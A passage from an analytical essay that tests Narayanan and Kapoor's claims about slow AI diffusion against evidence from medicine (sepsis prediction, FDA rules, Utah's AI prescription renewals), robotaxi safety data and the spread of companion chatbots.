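Fast diffusion would overturn the conclusion. At present each hour of AI-assisted work saves about a third of an hour (2.2% of work hours saved, against 6.3% assisted). Suppose AI came to assist with half of all work hours within four years, and each assisted hour still saved as much. The time saved would equal 17.5% of work hours, and output per hour would be roughly 15% higher than today. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect a gain of 1.4% over three years. The calculation probably overstates the savings from later uses, since people tend to start with the tasks where AI helps most. But it also assumes that nobody reorganises anything, and the large gains from electricity came from reorganisation.

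When a technology takes twenty years to spread, much of the adjustment can happen as older employees retire and students choose other careers. If one spread in four years, about the length of a degree, young workers would feel the effects first, because they would graduate into a labour market quite unlike the one they had prepared for.

A jump in capability would do surprisingly little if people did not change how they used AI. If they kept using it for the same 6.3% of their hours, a model that finished all of that work instantly would free another 6.3% of working time. In this sense, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a laboratory discovery does not by itself transform an economy. Narayanan's example is translation, where AI came close to human quality nearly a decade ago but the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable because people now want far more text translated. The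 example is less clear-cut than he suggests, since the 2025 essay listed translators among the few occupations that had already suffered substantial job losses.

But a large enough jump in capability would change how people use AI, and the effect would depend on which capability improved. Faster and more accurate coding runs into the limit of 1.5 times. Better reliability would let firms leave agents to work unattended, and competence at deciding and delivering would remove the limit. Unlike electricity, an agent that could learn a firm's unwritten habits as a new employee does, and work with its existing systems and staff, would be a drop-in replacement, so the firm could gain from it before redesigning anything.

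Narayanan doubts that a laboratory can produce such an agent. He cites tacit knowledge, the existing systems that firms would have to connect, and laws that forbid some uses. These are good reasons to expect delay in a hospital or a bank, but they are weaker for a small company with modern software and few rules, or for a new company with no existing arrangements to replace. Hiring could change even sooner, because an employer who has seen a demonstration can freeze recruitment the same week.

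## AI in medicine

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread more slowly in hospitals than in most other places. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they claim that safety already places "extremely strong" limits on how fast AI is adopted for highly consequential tasks. Regulators often enforce these limits, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that adoption will generally stay slow in such work, and where new consequential uses arise, they write, "we can and must regulate them". This caution also supports the conclusion about accidents, since a hospital that tests a tool before relying on it has time to find its faults.

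### Epic's sepsis tool

Sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and patients do better if treatment starts early. Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released a tool in 2018 that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. By 2021 hundreds of hospitals were using it.

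That year a team at the University of Michigan published an independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, covering 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. According to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, 2,552 of these stays involved sepsis and the tool missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It raised alerts on 18% of all stays, so only about one in eight of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

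The researchers also measured the "area under the curve", which is the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. Epic had claimed 0.76 to 0.83, and the Michigan team found 0.63. Part of the gap comes from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which are too imprecise to be useful to doctors.

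A deeper fault was that the tool's inputs included whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so the order predicts a sepsis diagnosis very well, and it made the tool look accurate on historical records. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a feature "from the future" that is unavailable in real use. The order does appear in the patient's record, but only after the doctor has acted, when an alert is of little use.

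In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested a sepsis prediction tool on 77,582 Michigan hospital stays. They scored it three times, each time discarding more of its late predictions, to measure how much those predictions affected the result.

| Predictions counted | Area under the curve | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
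| Only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
| Only those also made before staff ordered a related test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% |

Some of the decline may reflect how little data exists early in a stay, but the tool did no better than chance in the period when a warning would have been most useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor use the case of Epic's sepsis prediction tool to explain why institutions are wary of complex models, whose errors are hard to catch in testing. But the original tool was a penalised logistic regression, essentially a weighted sum of its inputs, which is the simple, decades-old kind of model they say cautious institutions prefer. The more complex version that Epic released in November 2022, which combines many small decision trees, works better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong,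 Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions at four health systems. The new one scored between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old one between 0.65 and 0.84. Still, when the new version was set to catch 60% of cases, about three-quarters or more of its alerts were false.

Slow diffusion delays the replacement of bad tools as well as the adoption of new ones. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan test, 95 healthcare organisations used the new version and more than 100 still ran the original.

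The case also fits poorly with the conclusion about accidents. Academic researchers, not the market or a regulator, exposed the fault, and only after the tool had spread. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients. But hospitals can be more careful. Mass General Brigham, a large system in Massachusetts, ran the new version on 198,494 patient visits with the scores hidden from clinicians before considering whether to use it (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*).

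A tool that raises many false alarms can still help patients. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, reports that emergency patients whose clinicians saw the Epic warnings received antibiotics sooner than patients who had the usual care, and on average spent more days alive and out of hospital.

### The list of predictive models

Narayanan and Kapoor base their broader claim about high-stakes work on a survey of about 50 predictive systems in Wang, Kapoor and colleagues' *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). The researchers reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages. They read the top 100 results for "algorithm" in the New York Times, papers from a 2021 machine-learning conference, and descriptions of contests and datasets on Kaggle, a data science website. They found 47 systems in which machine learning predicted a person's future and somebody used the prediction to make a decision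 about that person. Most of these systems used old methods, typically regression with a few hand-picked variables. Narayanan and Kapoor infer from this in their 2025 essay that diffusion in these fields lags decades behind innovation, with safety as a major reason.

However, institutions may also keep an old method because nothing newer predicts much better, and Wang and colleagues themselves give evidence of this. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, had access to 137 variables, but a linear model with two variables was nearly as accurate. The credit-scoring company FICO tried more complex models, found them only slightly better and stayed with regression because people can interpret it. If a person's future is hard to predict by any method, courts and lenders have lost little by not adopting methods from twenty years of research.

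The list also does not cover chatbots. Wang and colleagues compiled it around the time of ChatGPT's release, and their definition excludes a doctor's use of a chatbot to suggest what a patient's condition might be.

### Cautious and bold adopters

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, centres its reply on this omission. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most conservative actors, while the most aggressive ones determine the speed of adoption. A hospital that wanted a sepsis tool had to hold meetings, pay the vendor, connect the software to its records and train its staff, whereas a doctor who wants a second opinion from a chatbot just types in the treatment plan. One of the group's members, a doctor in the San Francisco Bay Area, reports doing this regularly, as do a growing number of colleagues. Patients can also consult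 a chatbot without going through a doctor.

As evidence, the group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The figure matches a 2024 poll by the news site Fierce Healthcare and Sermo, a social network for physicians, described in the American Hospital Association's *Are AI Chatbots Ready to Aid in Clinical Decision-Making?* (2024). The poll had just over 100 respondents, all of them physicians who already used general-purpose chatbots. The share of all doctors who consulted a chatbot about clinical decisions must therefore have been lower, perhaps much lower.

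Larger surveys differ on how many doctors use AI. In Verasight's 2025 *Physicians Survey* of 840 American physicians, 54% did not use AI in their practice and 21% used it to support clinical decisions. The American Medical Association (AMA) found far more use in 2026. According to mHealthSpot's *Physician use of AI doubles to 81%*, 81% of nearly 1,700 doctors used AI professionally, up from roughly 40% in 2023, most commonly to summarise research and standards of care. The AMA figure counts every professional use, including paperwork, which probably explains part of the difference.

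On the S-shaped curve used earlier, a rise from 40% to 81% in three years implies that going from 10% to 90% would take about seven years. That is faster than any measure of general adoption in the previous section, even though Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would lead us to expect doctors to be among the later adopters. How heavily doctors use AI is harder to establish. The AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* reports that 40% of American doctors use OpenEvidence, a chatbot built for doctors, every day, but that is the company's own estimate. In a survey described in EMARKETER's *ChatGPT tops physicians' AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes*, 12% of clinicians said AI influenced their decisions significantly and 61% said it did to some degree.

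The AI Futures Project was therefore wrong about its figure but mostly right about the route. It is less clear that the boldest adopters determine how fast AI spreads in medicine. They determine when the first patients are exposed to a new risk, but the number exposed depends on how many others follow, and cautious hospitals do not have to.

### What the regulator covers

The FDA regulates products, and it does not regulate how doctors practise. Which software counts as a product under its authority depends on a law from 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act. Under that law, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets all four of these conditions:

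1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from tests and monitors.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's data or clinical references.
3. It supports a health professional's decision and does not make the decision.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

Under the first condition, the FDA regulates software that spots polyps during a colonoscopy. It has approved about half a dozen such programs, and according to Medicine@Brown, Brown University's medical magazine, randomised trials show that they raise detection rates by up to 30%. But a program that reads a written case and suggests possible diagnoses to a doctor can be exempt from regulation.

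On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on these conditions. Critics had accused the agency of adding restrictions that Congress had not written, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The new guidance is looser, and the FDA will ease enforcement for certain software that gives a professional a single diagnosis or treatment, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). The lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that the agency made these changes without asking for public comment. The FDA's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI, although the guidance never specifically mentions AI.

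The exemption covers only tools for professionals, not software that advises patients. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's existing policies still apply to patient software that meets the definition of a device. But that definition depends on what the software is intended for, and it fits poorly with a general-purpose chatbot that people happen to ask about chest pain. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, according to Columbia Vagelos College of Physicians and Surgeons' *Paging 'Dr. ChatGPT'*.

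Regulation thus slows the spread of AI in medicine less than the 2025 essay suggests. It holds back software that reads scans but hardly affects a doctor's conversation with a chatbot, and the FDA relaxed it while use was rising. This does not settle whether the FDA was wrong to relax it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call it a credible concern that rules for high-risk AI are already too onerous.

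The fourth condition also relies on a human approving every AI decision. "AI as Normal Technology" argues that this human usually ends up approving decisions without really checking them, or loses out to a less safe competitor who skips the approval step.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah went further than letting AI advise doctors and began a pilot in which an AI system made by Doctronic handles requests to renew prescriptions. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a Stanford paper, the state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to a contract with safety and privacy terms.

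The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions. The system can renew a licensed professional's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the system's output before any renewal is issued for the first 250 patients and after issuance for the next 1,000, and the system passes complex cases to a clinician.

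The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit yet after about three months of the state's AI prescription refill pilot. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system had found potential vulnerabilities, but the Office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with those recommendations 91% of the time. However, the physicians worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has begun an independent review.

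The planned reviews can rule out only frequent serious injuries. If a system treats *n* patients without a serious injury, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. That limit is 1.2% after 250 patients and 0.24%, or one patient in about 400, after all 1,250. A rate that high would be alarming for routine renewals. The reviews are enough to decide whether the pilot should grow, but not to justify removing doctors from renewals across the country.

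Medical Economics (2026) reports that Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which had not expected the pilot, demanded in April that it be shut down immediately, saying that automated renewals bypass clinical safeguards. State officials kept it running. In May the Office published a *Policy Memorandum* (2026) on whether Doctronic should need access to the records of a patient's regular doctor.

Both sides of the argument about diffusion can cite Utah's pilot as evidence. It advances in stages, with narrow limits and more oversight than most doctors get, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to extend trust. But a single state was able to set aside its own rules and overrule its licensing board, so regulation slowed adoption only as long as the officials in charge wanted it to.

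### Informal use, harm and benefit

Doctors' private use of chatbots counts as diffusion under the 2025 essay's definition if a growing number of individual decisions to use a technology is enough. But the definition also includes accompanying changes in organisations, norms and laws, and few of these have happened. In a survey by Doximity, another network for physicians, 47% of respondents said their institution's process for making decisions about AI was "still evolving", and only 8% called it clear.

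Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a doctor who consults a chatbot still makes the decision, so the consequential task has not passed to AI. This is a good reply about jobs or costs, because a hospital saves little until it reorganises. It does not help much with accidents, because a wrong dose harms the patient whether or not the hospital has a policy on chatbots.

The evidence on whether chatbots improve doctors' performance is mixed, and much of it concerns models that companies have since replaced. In one 2024 experiment, doctors who solved cases with ChatGPT did no better than doctors without it, while ChatGPT alone did better than both groups, according to Longreads' *If A.I. Can Diagnose Patients, What Are Doctors For?* (2025). In an earlier comparison at a Boston hospital, a chatbot had a median score of 10 out of 10 for clinical reasoning, against 9 for senior doctors and 8 for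 trainees, according to the American Hospital Association. But the chatbot's answers contained incorrect reasoning significantly more often than the trainees' did.

Missing context is a particular danger. The chief medical officer of Wolters Kluwer, which sells a competing reference tool, asked Microsoft's Copilot how to treat a urinary infection and deliberately left out that the imaginary patient was pregnant. Copilot recommended antibiotics that could have harmed the fetus. A doctor seeing the patient would probably mention the pregnancy or catch the mistake, and 97% of respondents to the Fierce Healthcare poll said they check chatbots' answers. But a patient using a chatbot at home may not know that pregnancy affects which antibiotics are safe.

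None of these experiments followed real patients, and informal use makes that hard to do. Epic's tool left a score in every patient's record, so the Michigan researchers could count the cases it missed, but a chat on a doctor's phone may leave no trace in the hospital's files. Patients' own use often goes unreported too. In the AMA survey, 29% of physicians said no patient had told them about using a chatbot, while 30% believed at least half of their patients used one, according to The ASCO Post's *AMA Survey Finds Rapid Growth in Physician AI Adoption*. If a chatbot contributes to an injury, the hospital may never find out, and neither the market nor the regulator can respond to a harm that nobody has connected to the product.

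### Accidents under fast diffusion and a capability jump

The conclusion about accidents would largely hold even if AI diffused quickly, at least where institutions delegate work to it formally. A hospital or a state can limit which drugs the AI handles, review the first thousand cases and stop if something goes wrong. These measures work at any speed of diffusion, provided institutions don't skip them to keep up with others. The sepsis tool gives reason to worry that they will, since hundreds of hospitals adopted it during a period that Narayanan and Kapoor would call slow.

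Informal use offers much less protection. Doctors make different mistakes from one another, whereas a fault in a popular chatbot can affect thousands of consultations in the same week. The developer can correct the fault for everyone in a day, which is an advantage over Epic's tool, since a hundred-odd organisations still use the old version. But somebody has to notice the fault first, and fast diffusion exposes more patients in the meantime.

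Patients would not necessarily be safer after a capability jump, even though the model would presumably make fewer errors. In an invented example, a model is wrong in 10% of cases and doctors catch nine in ten of its errors, so 1% of patients get a wrong decision. A much better model is wrong in only 2% of cases, but doctors have come to trust it and catch only three in ten of its errors, so 1.4% of patients get a wrong decision. Doctors already have a related worry, and 88% of those in the AMA survey cited a potential loss of skills as a concern. If the model became good enough, however, patients would be better off even if nobody checked it, and requiring a doctor's approval could itself cause deaths.

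It takes time to find out which of these situations we are in. Epic released the second version of its sepsis tool in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, and the test at four health systems appeared in February 2026. Chatbots went through several generations in between. A sudden improvement would make the existing evidence out of date just when hospitals and patients had the strongest reason to rely on the new model. It would also make the FDA's fourth condition harder to meet, because a doctor can independently review the basis for a recommendation only if the doctor can still follow the reasoning.

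## Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are Narayanan and Kapoor's main modern example for their claim that companies have long competed by cutting back on safety, and that the remedies are known. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they write that such competition is common partly because customers cannot easily judge how safe a product is. Regulators can respond by setting standards and inspecting companies, making them liable for injuries, or requiring labels and certificates.

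### Why it took two decades

Developers improve self-driving cars in repeated rounds. The cars collect data as they drive, engineers use it to improve the software, and the improved cars can handle more realistic conditions, which yield better data. Because mistakes on the road can kill people, developers could make each round only somewhat larger than the last.

Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009, and Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Waymo drove just 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix that year, according to *Rise of the machines* (2026) by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, researchers at the institute, which American insurers fund.

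Waymo (2023) reported that its first million driverless miles included two collisions of the kind that people normally report to the police. Human drivers in the IIHS study had about four per million miles. The difference could be luck, since a fleet that crashed as often as those drivers would still have two or fewer such collisions in a million miles about 23% of the time.

Deaths are far rarer. The human drivers in the study had about one fatal crash per 45 million miles. By the same rule that gave the limits for Utah's prescription pilot, a fleet would have to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash before anyone could be 95% confident that its fatal crash rate was lower than theirs. No responsible company would drive an unproven fleet that far just to find out, so companies have to expand in stages and judge each stage by its less serious crashes.

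### Four companies

Narayanan and Kapoor compare how four companies approached safety. Alphabet's Waymo expanded cautiously, published safety data voluntarily and had the best safety record. General Motors' Cruise expanded more aggressively and had a worse record. Critics often accused Tesla of using its customers as test subjects, and Uber's self-driving unit was notorious for its lax safety culture. By April 2025, when the essay appeared, Cruise was about to shut down and Uber had been forced to sell its unit. Tesla faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, but the consequences for the company were still unclear.

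"AI as Normal Technology" argues that safety caused commercial success among self-driving car companies. Four companies are too few to establish this by correlation. Tesla's result is still open, which leaves three, and the safest of three would be the most successful a third of the time even if safety made no difference. Money could also explain both the caution and the success. Alphabet pledged up to $5 billion to Waymo in July 2024, according to Quartz, and Waymo (2026) announced a further $16 billion from investors. A company with patient owners can afford to go slowly and outlast its rivals. A careful company that failed for lack of money would be evidence against the paper's claim, but its comparison does not include one.

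Cruise's poor safety record is hard to quantify. In 2023 its driverless cars had 38 crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged serious enough, or possibly serious enough, to report to the police, compared with 16 for Waymo's, even though Cruise stopped driverless operation in October. But Cruise did not publish the mileage the researchers needed to calculate its crash rate.

The Uber and Cruise cases are better evidence than the correlation. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. In 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues write that these two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programmes. A single notorious crash, rather than a high average crash rate, did the damage in each case. Care makes such a crash less likely, but a careless company may still avoid one for years by luck.

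"AI as Normal Technology" also seems to underrate regulation. It calls regulation's role "small but helpful", yet says that Cruise fell behind Waymo largely because it lost its licence. If so, regulators caused much of the outcome that the comparison appears to credit to the market. This supports the conclusion that regulation can stop a race, but weakens the idea that careless companies fail on their own. We also do not know whether Waymo would have stayed cautious if Cruise had kept expanding and taken most of the customers.

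### Robotaxis in 2026

Waymo has grown quickly since then, from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025 and 500,000 in late March 2026, a tenfold increase in 22 months. The April 2025 and March 2026 figures come from the forecasting site FutureSearch. Waymo's total driverless mileage rose from 127 million in September 2025 (CleanTechnica, *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2025) to more than 220 million in March 2026 (Quartz, 2026) and 271.3 million in June (Waymo). The cars now cover about 50 million miles every three months, as much as they did from 2021 through 2024.

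New cities also open faster. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought the total to 14 in September 2026. Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet in each area add up to at least 3,600 cars (reproduced in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). In Dallas, Waymo took six months to expand service from riders on a waiting list to anyone with the app, according to its *From the road* (2026). In San Diego and Tampa it took about six weeks. Waymo still adds freeways last, after testing them without passengers.

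There are signs that Waymo's growth is slowing. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analyses figures from California's utilities commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Waymo gave 1.53 million driverless rides in the state in September 2026, a record and 50% more than a year earlier. But it gave 3% fewer rides in the third quarter than in the second, apparently in part because it had stopped using freeways for more than two months. Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their miles that quarter without a passenger. Alphabet has not updated its national figure for weekly rides since March.

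On the S-shaped curve used earlier, a service that doubles every year would take about six years to go from 10% to 90% of its market, and one that grows by 50% a year would take about eleven. Robotaxis are still far below 10%. In the cities and years that IIHS studied, people drove about 4,400 miles for every mile Waymo drove without a driver, and Waymo has grown only severalfold since.

A technology can spend two decades in development and then spread quickly once it works. It is therefore risky to infer from a long history of disappointing results that regulators will have plenty of time. Self-driving cars can spread only as fast as people can build, charge and clean them, a limit that software doesn't have.

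### Crash rates

Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same four areas from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial scrapes, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the description of every incident and kept only those for which a reasonable person would have called the police, which were 22% of the 736 crashes involving any company's self-driving cars. The table gives crashes per million miles, excluding freeways.

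| Area | Waymo, all crashes | Human drivers, all crashes | Waymo, injury crashes | Human drivers, injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 0.31 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 0.39 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 0 | 1.42 |
| Total | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.28 | 1.49 |

Waymo's overall rate was 68% lower than the human average, with an uncertainty range of 60% to 75%. The Austin figure is based on only two Waymo crashes. About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which helps explain why they caused fewer injuries. The human average also includes people who were drunk or looking at their phones, so the study does not show that Waymo drives better than an attentive person.

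Waymo's analysis, which covers driving through June 2026, finds 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, close to the 81% that IIHS found. But the two analyses use very different human crash rates for San Francisco: 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's and 1.27 in IIHS's. Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive most. The correction raises the rate by only about half, so most of the difference must come from which streets each analysis counts. Both find that Waymo is much safer than human drivers, but how much safer in a given city depends heavily on the human rate used for comparison.

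More recent official data support the same conclusion. In California, Waymo reported 201 collisions in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 in the second, although its cars drove 18% further. The rate, which counts any contact, was 6.0 per million miles, the lowest in the seven quarters the commission has published in this format. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that the number of crashes in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet grew, but the rate per mile fell and most crashes were minor.

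### What regulators had ready

Narayanan and Kapoor credit American regulators with foresight. Several agencies at different levels of government shared the work. They mostly set standards and gathered evidence, but they could also revoke licences. California has required reports of crashes during testing since 2014, and the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required them nationally since 2021. Waymo still needs permission to expand in California, its largest market, where the state let it grow from five counties to 18 in August 2026.

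NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven, so its database can't be used to calculate a company's crash rate. IIHS could study Waymo only because Waymo chooses to publish its mileage. The researchers also had to reduce 1,692 federal crash records to 977 separate incidents, and companies had redacted parts of nearly every description. Their study appeared in July 2026 with data that ended in December 2024, and it covers less than a fifth of the miles Waymo had driven by then. The researchers call this method unsustainable as fleets grow, and the IIHS president said the present system could not continuously monitor a large expansion.

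Regulators thus used the years of slow diffusion to acquire the power to stop a dangerous company, but they still lack a good way to identify one. Fixing this would take little effort. Teoh and colleagues recommend that companies report their monthly mileage for each location, separating driverless from supervised driving. California publishes quarterly figures within about two months, which shows that something close to this is practical.

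### What an AI agent would lack

Regulation worked as well as it did because a car crash is visible, usually has an identifiable cause and can lead regulators to revoke a company's licence. Regulators could also draw on more than a century of road safety work, including police reports, injury categories and a human crash rate for comparison. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that in the early decades of the car, people did not regard safety as the manufacturer's responsibility.

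A general-purpose AI agent that handles email, accounts and contracts has few of these advantages. If it enters a wrong figure in a contract, the mistake may surface a year later or never. One company may have trained the model, another built it into a product and a third given it the instructions, whereas Waymo develops its driving software and in most cities runs the taxi service too. Good logs could make an agent's actions easier to trace than a human employee's, but only if somebody has to keep them and show them to investigators. (Logs help less with harms whose causes are hard to establish, as with companion chatbots.)

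The biggest difference is that an American company can put an agent to work in its office without a regulator's permission, so there is no permission to withdraw after an accident. Where agents work in a licensed profession, regulators can punish the hospital or law firm that uses them, and those customers can press the developer to improve. That is slower and less direct than taking Cruise's cars off the road. There is also no obvious unit, like the mile, for comparing agents' error rates with people's. An agent performs thousands of different tasks, and nobody knows how often people get most of them wrong.

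### Teenagers learn faster

The AI Futures Project rejects the idea that self-driving cars show a general limit on how fast AI can learn from the real world. Teenagers learn to drive within a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. The group concludes that self-driving cars have been delayed by poor data efficiency, since AI systems need far more experience than people to learn the same thing. It expects data efficiency to improve along with other AI skills and sees no reason for it to stop at the human level.

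This is a strong objection to treating two decades as typical. Teenagers have spent some sixteen years watching how people and objects move, but a modern AI model also starts with extensive general knowledge. If a future system needed only a few hundred hours of practice, much of the loop that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would disappear.

The objection applies less to the time needed to prove a system safe. A driving test can be short because examiners know roughly how a teenager who passes it will behave on other roads. They have no comparable experience with a new kind of AI, which may pass every test and then make a mistake that no human would. However quickly the AI learned, it would still have to drive around 136 million miles to prove its safety with respect to fatal crashes. Waymo's present fleet would cover that distance in about eight months, but a cautious company would not run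 new software on its whole fleet before it had that proof. Better simulations could shorten the process if regulators had good reason to trust them.

### Races under fast diffusion and a capability jump

If robotaxis went from 10% to 90% of city trips in four years, regulators could still refuse permission to expand, so the conclusion about races would probably still hold in this industry, provided regulators had timely data. With an 18-month delay like that of the IIHS study, robotaxis would already have 37% of trips by the time regulators saw a problem in figures from the 10% mark. With California's two-month delay, they would have about 12%.

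The threat of revocation would weaken as people came to depend on the cars. Few people needed Cruise in 2023, but a city that had given up most of its buses and private cars could hardly ban its main robotaxi company overnight. Regulators would need smaller penalties, such as closing certain roads to a company or capping its fleet. A company can withdraw part of its service and keep the rest running, as Waymo did when it suspended freeway rides in 2026. Faults would also affect more cars at once. Waymo has already recalled almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), and that is roughly its whole fleet.

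A capability jump would challenge the conclusion more. If a new model could drive almost anywhere with little practice, dozens of companies could enter the market within a year, none of them with a safety record. Waymo's 271 million miles would be little evidence of how new software would perform, even Waymo's own. Delay would also do harm if the new systems were good. At the rates IIHS found, moving a billion miles from human drivers to Waymo would avoid about 1,200 injury crashes, so companies that wanted to skip the usual stages would have a reasonable argument. Regulators could still insist on those stages, because their power over permits does not depend on how the software works.

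General-purpose agents would not have to pass through such stages. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI races "sector specific", but a developer that cut testing short to release an agent before a rival would pass the same faults to banks, hospitals and shops at once. Each sector's regulator could act only on the uses it oversees, and none would have authority over the early release.

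## Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots are AI systems that people use for company, emotional support or role-play. They reached the public without a permit, a trial period or a regulator of their own. Some are built for this purpose, such as Replika, which offers an artificial friend, and Character.AI, where chatbots play fictional characters, romantic partners and therapists. People also use general-purpose chatbots this way. California's legal definition covers any chatbot that is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. The lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect this to include some general-purpose chatbots.

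In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks. If comforting a suicidal teenager counts as a consequential task, companion use is a good candidate for the first case of such adoption.

### How many people, and how quickly

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Most of these users turned to a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT.

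Survey figures for minors vary widely. *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), a survey by the American non-profit Common Sense Media, found that 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion and over half used one at least a few times a month. Only about a third had used one for social interaction or relationships. In autumn 2025, the survey for Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 16% of teenagers had used a chatbot for casual conversation. In March 2026, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* found that 37% of children aged 9 to 17 who use AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, or about 32% of all children that age.

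Much of the variation comes from definitions. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classified 620,699 ChatGPT conversations. It found that 4.90% touched on mental health, but only 0.21% involved a real person explicitly asking for help with a psychological problem.

The best measure of growth covers mental health advice, which is a narrower use than companionship. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for such advice by November 2025. The team's earlier survey, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, used slightly different wording and found 13.1% in February and March of that year. At that pace, on the S-shaped curve used earlier, this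 use would grow from 10% to 90% in about seven years, roughly as fast as AI has spread among doctors.

Narayanan and Kapoor would ask how intensively people use these systems. Only 5.8% of the young people who had sought such advice did so daily or almost daily, or about 1% of the age group. That share would be negligible for the economy, but here it means nearly half a million young Americans. If harm is concentrated among heavy users, low average use does little to rule it out.

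### From release to regulation

The table starts when Character.AI opened to the public, two months before ChatGPT.

| Date | Event | Months since start |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Character.AI opens to the public | 0 |
| February 2023 | Italy's data protection authority orders Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to minors | 5 |
| March 2023 | A Belgian newspaper reports the suicide of a man who had confided in a chatbot for weeks | 6 |
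| February 2024 | Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old Character.AI user in Florida, dies by suicide | 17 |
| October 2024 | His mother sues Character.AI | 25 |
| August 2025 | The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April, sue OpenAI | 35 |
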